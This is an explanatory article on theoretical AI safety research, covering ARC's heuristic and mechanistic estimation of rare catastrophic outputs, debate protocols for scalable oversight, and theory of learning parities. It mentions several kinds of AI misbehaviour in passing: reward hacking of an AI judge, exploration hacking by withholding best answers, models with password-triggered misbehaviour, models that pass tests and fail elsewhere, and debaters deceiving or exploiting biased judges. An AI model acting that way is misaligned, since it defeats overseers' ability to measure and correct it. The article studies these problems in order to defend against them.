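The paper also has a small circuit with three input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The task is to estimate how often it outputs 1. A circuit that behaves as the paper describes is

w = z1 XOR z3

output = ((z1 OR z2) AND w) XOR ((z2 OR z3) AND w)

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If we treat the inputs to every gate as independent, each OR gives 1 with probability 3/4, w is 1 with probability 1/2, and each AND gives 1 with probability 3/8. The estimate for the output is then 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or 47%. The true figure is 2/8, since only the inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 produce a 1.

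The estimate is too high because both ANDs depend on w. When w is 0 the output is 0, and when w is 1 the output is the XOR of the two ORs. If we account for this but still treat the ORs as independent, the estimate becomes 1/2 × (2 × 3/4 × 1/4) = 3/16, or 19%. But whenever w is 1, exactly one of z1 and z3 is 1, so one OR gives 1 and the other equals z2. The exact answer is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With three inputs it would have been quicker to try all eight cases, but nobody can try every case with 300.

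Christiano and colleagues want to turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. A proof checker takes a claim and a proposed proof, and gives no verdict unless the proof is valid. Their counterpart, a heuristic estimator, would take a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and would always return a best guess. They list properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and if it is given a proof that a quantity cannot be negative, its estimate of that quantity should be at least zero.

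They knew of no estimator that had every property on their list. Their own candidate, cumulant propagation, can give a negative estimate for the average of a square. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If the covariance of X and Z is missing, the method fills in zero, and its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 7.2 = −1.2.

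More arguments do not always improve an estimate, either. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1, we might guess 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 moves the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the new guess is worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who selects arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed.

A revision can also overturn an estimate that looked certain. Under the rule, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ almost surely has a solution in positive whole numbers, though solutions should be rare, with about three expected for a and b up to a million. A search in that range finds none, which had a 5% chance of happening under the rule. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions,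 there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

### A conjecture about coincidences

Revising an estimate only works if there is structure to find. ARC's researchers believe there is, partly because of mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. In 2025 Eric Neyman proposed a precise version in a post for ARC, *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

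It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Take a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. According to the computational no-coincidence conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice, such that:

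- for every C with property P, some advice whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

To see why property P would be a coincidence, let n = 10, so that the circuit has 30 bits. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has a chance of 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 such outputs. For general n, there are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, each with a chance of 2^(−n), so we expect 2^n such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, that is roughly 10^(−445).

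Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, so it never produces a hit. The conjecture is that every circuit without hits has some feature that short advice can convey and an efficient algorithm can check.

Advice that V accepts does not prove that a circuit has no hits. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only the middle n bits affect whether an input is a hit, so there are 2^n cases, each with a 2^(−n) chance of being one. We expect one hit, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have no hits, and if it cannot distinguish them from those that do, it will accept those too.

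This leniency makes the conjecture plausible. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. If the second condition covered 100% of the circuits without the property, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which most theorists reject. Hilton, who leads ARC's research, explains in a comment that the 99% version only requires V to detect some structure that could produce the property. V could flag a circuit as "possibly structured" merely because its mix of gates looks unusual.

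There is little direct evidence so far. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones generated to have the property had a very obvious structure that explained it. A later post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), proves that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so under that assumption sceptics could refute it by refuting any of those versions. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, is unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might change its research direction. Even if it is true, it implies only that the advice exists, and somebody would still have to find it.

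### Competing with random sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on random inputs and average the results. In 2025 ARC adopted this as its standard of comparison. *Competing with sampling* sets out ARC's "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator at least as good as sampling. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation about as long as the weights. Given as much computing time as 1/ε² runs of the network, its squared error should be no more than ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves on average. To stop the explanation from simply containing the answer, the full version of the conjecture tests the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

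"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but an example in the post illustrates it. Suppose the explanation of a network with n input bits suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because the results cover only 100 inputs and there is no structural reason to expect the others to be similar. This counterintuitive answer avoids assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones, an assumption that fails for a network that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

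### Wide networks with random weights

The most complete result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The networks have L hidden layers of n neurons each, and their weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 2/n. The algorithm receives the weights of one such network and must estimate its average output over random Gaussian inputs without running it on any input.

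The algorithm carries a summary of the neurons' joint distribution from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants up to some order K. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution.

1. It starts from the input distribution, where each variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
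2. When the network multiplies by a weight matrix, the algorithm computes the new cumulants from the old ones by an exact formula.
3. When the network applies ReLU, the algorithm approximates the function by a series of polynomials and keeps only the terms that matter most.
4. At the output, it returns the estimated mean.

A toy network shows where the error comes from. Let x and y be independent standard Gaussian inputs, and let the network compute ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y)). ReLU(x) has mean 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and variance 0.341, so ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we treat this difference as Gaussian, the estimated average output is 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329. The true value is 0.282. The estimate is wrong because ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) is not Gaussian. It is exactly zero whenever x and y are both negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Adding a correction for the fourth-order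 cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions instead of two, and such sums are usually much closer to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues show that the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n^K, where n is the width, so with K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by about eight. To get this rate, they had to change the basic method in two ways. The covariance between two different neurons is small in a wide network, but the variance of a single neuron is not, so the algorithm has to take more care with terms in which the same neuron appears twice. For odd K, it also tracks one extra total from the next order. Without these changes, the error stopped falling with width.

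The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU. For a network of width n, sampling reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², because it needs about 1/ε² runs and each run takes about n² steps. The basic algorithm matches this. A faster version takes time of order n/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n² and shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. It is therefore faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n when the network is wide enough, but the theorem does not give the width required.

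Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer, giving their algorithms and sampling the same budget of arithmetic operations. At width 256, the best versions of their algorithms had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when it had four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard refinement of sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly, improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of about 10. The new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has optimised the code for real hardware.

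Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as networks become very deep, or for a narrow network when the required error keeps shrinking. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error grows with the ratio of depth to width, roughly as (L/n)^K. They have no good guarantees for weights that are trained or chosen by an adversary. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and their algorithm drops those cumulants. ARC compares their result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a method for updating the advice each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

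ARC has since developed similar methods for averages of random products, and has launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs.

### Rare and catastrophic outputs

Sampling estimates ordinary averages well enough that few developers need an alternative. It is less practical for rare events, because it takes about 1/p runs to see an event of probability p even once. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a developer who tests a million inputs will probably miss it, but a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce it about once a day.

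Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the work of estimating its behaviour. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. The catastrophe has a probability of 10^(−18), so sampling would need about 10^18 runs. Estimating each condition separately and multiplying the estimates takes roughly three million runs.

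ARC's first experiments on this problem used small language models, transformers with one, two and four layers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), which they had measured using 2^32 runs (about 4.3 billion). They then allowed each estimation method only 2^16 runs (65,536), too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

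One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that favours the target token, then weights each input to correct for the bias. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original gets a weight of 1/1,000. The other family, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Its best method splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across runs, so that 2^16 real runs yield 2^32 artificial ones. Both families gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the best.

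Importance sampling only works if a search can find inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with 256 output bits. No search can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output bits as independent and random gives an estimated probability of 2^(−256). A search would have similar difficulty with a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password.

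The test on random MLPs in the 2026 paper fits this hope better. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, and compared their method with sampling at a budget of 5,695 runs. For probabilities around 2 × 10^(−6), 100 times too small to estimate with that many samples, their method's typical error was less than 30%. It outperformed all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too small. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues the work on language models, proposing new scoring rules for such estimates and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps, then multiplies their probabilities.

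A good estimate could also help prevent the event. A disaster that happens on one in a billion inputs may never appear during ordinary training, which would then have nothing to correct. If the estimate of its probability varies smoothly with the weights, training can lower that estimate directly. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

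Low average risk does not protect against an attacker who searches for a bad input. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the risk over a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might meet. But if prompts are 100 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, and all equally likely, each has a probability of about 10^(−470). Ruling out even one bad prompt then requires distinguishing a risk of 10^(−470) from zero. An estimator that could do this for every network would answer the same coNP-hard questions as exact verification.

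### Is an estimate a guarantee?

The main objection to ARC's programme is that an estimate without a proven error bound guarantees nothing. When a verifier proves that an insulin pump's dose stays below two units, no later discovery about the network can change that. But an estimated overdose probability of 10^(−12) could be wrong by any factor, and anyone relying on the estimate would have no warning.

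ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, concedes that a mechanistic estimator could perform terribly. It replies that when an independence assumption fails, some argument explains the failure, and the estimator can take that argument as advice. This is a reason to expect that errors can be repaired, but it doesn't show the user whether the current estimate contains one. Before anyone noticed the identity for a³ + b³ = c³, the estimate of 1 would have looked as trustworthy as any other.

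ARC has a better answer in a version of its principle called "train and explain". A second algorithm watches the training process and builds the explanation as the network learns, using an amount of compute comparable to training itself. The error bound applies on average over the random choices made in training. A proof of this for a given architecture and training method would be a real guarantee, and nobody would have to verify the explanation separately. The guarantee would depend on training having followed the stated procedure and on inputs coming from the stated distribution. For random MLPs, the 2026 theorem already has this form. Because it bounds the mean squared error over all networks, at most 1% of them can have a squared error more than 100 times that bound, though the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

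Watching the training also matters because ARC plans to train models until their estimated risk of catastrophe is acceptably small, and such training rewards a change that wrongly lowers the estimate as much as one that makes the model safer. Inspecting the finished weights may not reveal the difference. Most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so that, if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. A network's weights might hide its workings in a similar way, but a record of how each piece of structure arose during training might reveal them.

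Defining a catastrophe remains a separate problem. ARC suggests that a group of AI models could judge the outputs, but notes that a cleverer model might deceive them. An accurate estimate would then give the rate at which the judges object, which may differ from the rate of catastrophes.

Nobody has yet shown that "train and explain" works for a fully trained network. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights. The ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group did not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning learned structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

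## Debate protocols with a limited judge

If AI models are to judge whether an output is catastrophic, as ARC suggests, a cleverer model must not be able to fool them. The same problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, arises whenever people train a system whose work they cannot fully check. Debate is one proposed solution. Two AI systems argue over a claim, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge does not have to be able to settle the claim alone, because each debater gains by pointing out the other's mistakes.

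Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Whether that holds for human judges and real questions is an empirical question, but one can prove it for precisely defined games and see from the proofs what it requires.

### Halving a dispute

Start with the number 3 and apply one rule eight times: square the number, add 1, and keep the last two digits. The correct sequence is

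3, 10, 1, 2, 5, 26, 77, 30, 1

Alice, the first debater, claims that the final number is 26. Bob, her opponent, denies it. The judge has time to apply the rule only once.

1. The judge asks Alice for the number after four steps. She answers 5, which is correct, so Bob disputes the second half of the calculation.
2. Asked for the number after six steps, she answers 78. Bob disputes steps five and six.
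3. Asked for the number after five steps, she answers 26, which is correct. Bob disputes step six, which now leads from 26 to 78.
4. The judge squares 26, adds 1 and gets 677. The last two digits are 77, so Alice loses.

She would have lost with any other answer too. If she gives a correct midpoint, the second half must contain an error, and if she gives a wrong one, the first half must. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no faulty half to choose.

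A calculation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds, because 2^20 is just over a million. The judge reads about 20 intermediate results and checks a single step. Bob has much more to do, because he must run all million steps himself to know the correct intermediate results. The calculation must also be deterministic, because two honest debaters could get different intermediate results if some steps depended on chance.

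### Debaters with unlimited computing power

A single AI that gives an answer with a certificate lets a polynomial-time judge settle NP problems. If a second AI may reply, the first needs a claim that survives every possible reply, which lets the judge settle harder questions. Each further statement adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play in front of a polynomial-time judge gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE.

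The formula game described earlier is a typical case. Two debaters can settle who has a winning strategy by playing the game once, and the judge only has to evaluate the formula at the end. But one game is good evidence only if both sides play perfectly, which the theorem assumes.

Counting primes shows how much that assumes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^300 and how many lie in each half of the range. Bob picks a half that she has miscounted, and they repeat this on that half until one number remains, which the judge tests for primality. The judge does about 300 rounds of easy arithmetic. But Bob needs correct counts of his own to pick the right half, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take him roughly 2^150 steps, or 10^45.

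Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. In their one experiment, which was much more modest, the judge was an image classifier that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

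### Honest debaters with a limited budget

A second debater is useful because a proof method that works with one does not extend to human judgement. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that one untrusted prover of unlimited power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE statement by answering a series of random questions. But his method needs an exact description of the computation, and nobody can supply one for human judgement. We can ask a person for a verdict on a case, but we cannot see the procedure that produced it. Shamir's theorem does not hold in general for computations that query such a black box.

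*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that competition between two debaters avoids this problem without requiring the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, writes out her whole computation, including her prediction of the human verdict wherever the computation needs one. The other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Either debater can also question a fresh copy of the other that has not seen the debate, which makes it harder to tailor answers to the question.

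If the computation has T steps, the honest side needs time of order T log T, which is only a little more than the task itself takes. The number of human verdicts stays constant however large T is. The honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

Human verdicts vary, so a second version lets debaters state probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks Alice to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study, predicting that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

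This version depends on a number K, which measures how much small errors in the verdicts' probabilities can change the final probability. If changing every verdict's probability by 0.01 can change the final probability by at most 0.03, then K is 3. The judge needs a number of verdicts proportional to K², so the method takes less work than checking all T steps only when K is well below the square root of T. For some computations, K is as large as T.

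A constant number of verdicts can still be large. With the published protocol's constants and K = 1, a disputed step requires about 20 million sampled verdicts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of this theorem in Lean 4, with different constants.

Two assumptions matter more than the constants: the debaters must be able to predict human verdicts accurately, and there must be a written argument of polynomial length that a sufficiently patient person could check in full. Debate then saves that person nearly all of the reading, but it does not reach conclusions the person could never have checked.

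*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to protocols with a single prover. An efficient prover must convince an even more efficient verifier of the result of a computation that queries a black box. These protocols seem to need the computation to have extra structure, such as a result that doesn't change when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

To write everything out for a large change she made to a computer program, Alice would have to document why every line works. In a recursive debate, she can start with a summary and give details only where Bob asks. He might claim that one function returns the wrong value, and she might cite a software library's manual in response. He might then reply that the company runs a different version of that library. A human can check the version number without understanding the program.

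This fails if Bob knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the error. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had appeared in debate experiments, and named it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor of x. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob must know roughly where a factor lies to pick a false one. If he guesses wrongly, he disputes a true statement and loses. If he could choose correctly every time, he would have factored x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

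Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. She needs very little computing power to produce the argument, while Bob would need an enormous amount to refute it. The judge cannot side with Bob whenever he says a flaw exists somewhere, because he could say the same about a correct argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she is wrong.

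If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice cannot identify the false one either, so she will probably choose a true one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she cannot find.

The protocol must also stop Bob from giving every claim a low probability. At each level, it compares his earlier estimate for a claim with the estimate implied by his new probabilities for the claim's parts. At the last level, it compares his estimate with a human verdict. The stakes grow with each level, so an honest Alice eventually wins back more than she lost through Bob's earlier false estimates.

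For this to work, her argument must be stable. Let ε be the largest chance that any single subclaim is wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε, even when errors in different subclaims tend to occur together. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. If only 50 of the 99 support the drug, a single error overturns the majority, and ρ is 50. An argument in which every one of ten steps must hold has a ρ of 10.

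Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice can find a stable decomposition and answer all its subclaims, honesty guarantees her a certain minimum average payoff against any Bob. They also prove that for any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff close to that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. The second result doesn't need stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones.

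In this proof, Bob may need far more computing power than Alice. With q subclaims at each level, the bound on his size contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. Nobody can build him using the proof's method either, because it corrects his estimates against the true answers. AISI's complexity-theory agenda describes this exponential-time construction as probably unavoidable and invites theorists to prove that or find a counterexample.

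The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three theorists who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. The corrected version, which contains no experiments, appeared in July 2026.

### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors in those subclaims. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

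In the example with 66 supporting studies, Bob picks one at random, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the studies do not support the drug, so his chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. After d levels, the chance of exposing a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d, and debaters can repeat the debate to raise this chance.

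With ρ = 4 and five levels, the chance that one debate exposes a false claim is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would expose it with 99% probability. Checking every subclaim at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each of five levels would take about 9.5 billion verdicts.

This protocol's guarantee holds for every question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over a stated distribution of questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

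The protocol disallows Alice's false argument that x is prime. If she splits the range into ten parts that must all be free of divisors, ρ is 10, which exceeds a limit of 4. If she splits it in two each time, ρ is only 2, but she needs hundreds of levels, and the rules fix the number of levels in advance. She would lose in the same way if x were prime, unless she found a more robust argument.

Mathematical proofs generally have this all-or-nothing structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove such steps in Lean and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In practice, arguments often mix the two. In an example from AISI's agenda, a debater first interprets the question and then presents plenty of evidence, so one mistake in the interpretation can invalidate everything after it.

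Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if Bob and the judge can only ask for human verdicts. If the best decomposition has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, an honest Bob and the judge must together consult human judgement on the order of ρ^d times. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works, and nobody has yet shown what that knowledge could be.

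### How much communication agreement takes

All these theorems take human verdicts as given, and most of them don't count the resources the debaters use to predict those verdicts. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi studies how much people and AI systems would have to communicate before they agreed about what is wanted. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task, which has at most D states. The agents start with different priors and exchange messages about what they expect.

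They have reached agreement when, for every objective f, any two agents A and B satisfy

P( |E_A[f] − E_B[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

Here E_A[f] is the score that A expects, ε is the tolerance, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents can get there with a number of messages of order

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²)

For one objective, one person and one AI, this simplifies to D + 1/(ε²δ²). Ignoring constants, the second term is 10,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1. If ten yes-or-no facts describe the task, D is 1,024 and the total is about 11,000 messages. With 100 such facts, D is about 10^30. Aaronson had shown earlier that two agents who start with the same prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 here, regardless of D.

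Those figures are upper bounds, so a better protocol might beat them. Nayebi's lower bound applies to every protocol and depends on the number of objectives, M, and the number of agents, N. If M or N grows exponentially in n, say as 2^n, so does the communication required, however clever the agents are.

This obstacle comes from the agents' lack of information about each other, not from NP-hardness. The agents in the model already have unlimited computing power, so a proof that P = NP would not help them. When Nayebi gives them limited computing power and noisy messages, the time they need under his protocols grows exponentially in D, M and N.

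The AAAI 2026 version of the paper concludes that agreeing on a small set of safety values is more tractable than agreeing on all human values. The bounds support this with respect to M, but cutting M to 1 leaves D unchanged, so it also helps if the chosen value depends on few facts. For example, "The pump never delivers more than two units an hour" and "The AI never manipulates anyone" are both single values, but the first depends on one number, while the second could depend on almost anything about a conversation.

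Agreement is also weaker than correctness, since a person and an AI can agree on a harmful objective.

### What training would have to achieve

The debate theorems describe how ideal players would behave, and a developer has to train players that come close to this. In prover-estimator debate, training aims for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response to it. If training gets close enough to such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε now stands for a chosen error level.

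The theorem requires play to be very close to equilibrium. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 0.01, it guarantees 95% correct answers only if neither side can gain more than ε/ρ^6, or about 0.0000024 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1, by changing its strategy. It also requires that Alice's decomposition be unstable, or contain a subclaim she cannot answer, on at most about two questions in a million.

Alice's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded only if Bob is close to his best response, because she can also score well by giving wrong answers to a badly trained Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The protocol of Li and colleagues makes this easier, since an ordinary program could play Bob whenever the sensitivity calculation is manageable. The remaining difficulty is that a false claim may survive 1,023 of 1,024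 debates, so Alice has only a weak incentive to be honest unless each question is debated many times.

Training may also fail to find an equilibrium that exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight, because earlier theory mostly concerns whether a judge can certify a correct answer. Learning can fail through exploration hacking, in which a model withholds its best answers so that training cannot reinforce them. AISI's agenda includes finding a protocol that provably prevents this.

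Even perfect training would optimise for the wrong goal if the judges were wrong. Human judges tend to share biases, so asking more people does not remove them, and a debater could learn to steer every dispute towards a question that people reliably get wrong. AISI asks whether the estimator could block such questions. The agenda also covers tasks with many equally acceptable answers, where a model might choose among them to serve its own aims. For questions that nobody can settle, where current theorems guarantee nothing, it proposes proving the weaker property that the debate returns the model's honest best guess.

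Experiments so far test looser versions of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge gives more accurate rewards after a debate than after seeing the answer alone or hearing from a single adviser. It cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and overseen. But the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

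*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models on mathematical problems with a weaker AI model as judge. Reward hacking here means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but the trained model's accuracy levelled off below what training on verified answers achieves, and the method used more computing power than the baseline. According to the paper, debate may work less well on value judgements and other questions without a checkable answer, because an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. These are also the questions for which people most need an alternative to checking the answer themselves.

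## Learning parity functions by gradient descent

Debate works only if training produces players close to the ideal ones. The usual training method, gradient descent, measures how a small change to each weight would change the error on a batch of examples, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This is not guaranteed in general to find good weights. Learning parity functions is a simple task for which theorists can say fairly exactly when gradient descent succeeds.

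### Finding the hidden bits

Each example is a string of n random bits with a label. The label is 1 if k particular bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out from the examples which k bits determine the label. With n = 50, there are 19,600 possible subsets for k = 3 and about 1.3 × 10^14 for k = 25.

The learner does not need much data. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so 20 examples will usually leave only one of the 19,600 candidates, and 55 will usually leave only one of the 1.3 × 10^14. The trouble is that a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than one with no correct bits, since both are right half the time. If the label depends on bits 1, 2 and 3, and the learner guesses bits 1, 2 and 4, the guess is right exactly when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time.

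Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, avoids this problem. Let s₁ be 1 if the first bit counts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on. With four bits, the examples might be:

- 1000 has label 0, so s₁ = 0.
- 1100 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ is odd and s₂ = 1.
- 0110 has label 0, so s₂ + s₃ is even and s₃ = 1.
- 0011 has label 1, so s₃ + s₄ is odd and s₄ = 0.

The parity depends on the second and third bits. Random examples give messier equations, but a computer can solve them in about n³ steps, whatever k is. For n = 50, that is about 125,000 steps.

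This stops working when some labels are wrong. If one label in ten is wrong, a sum of 25 equations has the right answer only 50.2% of the time. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known method for noisy labels and k proportional to n takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is only a little better than exponential. Cryptographers have built several schemes on the belief that noisy parity is hard to learn.

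### What an average can reveal

Gradient descent has difficulty learning parities even without noise, because it works with averages. Michael Kearns's statistical query model, from the 1990s, describes learners of this kind. The learner receives averages, each with a small error, instead of individual examples. It can query the average of any quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on an example and its label.

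Suppose each answer can be off by up to 0.1. If the labels were coin flips, the average would be some number a. With a real parity function, the average differs from a by an amount that depends on the hidden subset. Different parity functions are uncorrelated, so the squares of these differences, summed over all possible subsets, total at most 1. At most 100 subsets can therefore move the average by more than 0.1. For all the others, a is an acceptable answer, so one query rules out at most 100 candidates. The learner may need about 196 queries for k = 3 and more than a trillion for k = 25. For a fixed k, the number of queries grows like n^k.

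A gradient is also an average over examples. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses a bound on how much the gradient can vary from one hidden subset to another. If the gradient is about 1 in size and there are 1.3 × 10^14 candidate subsets, the part that depends on the hidden subset is typically smaller than 10^(−7). Averaging over m examples leaves a random error of about 1/√m, so detecting that part would take about 10^14 examples.

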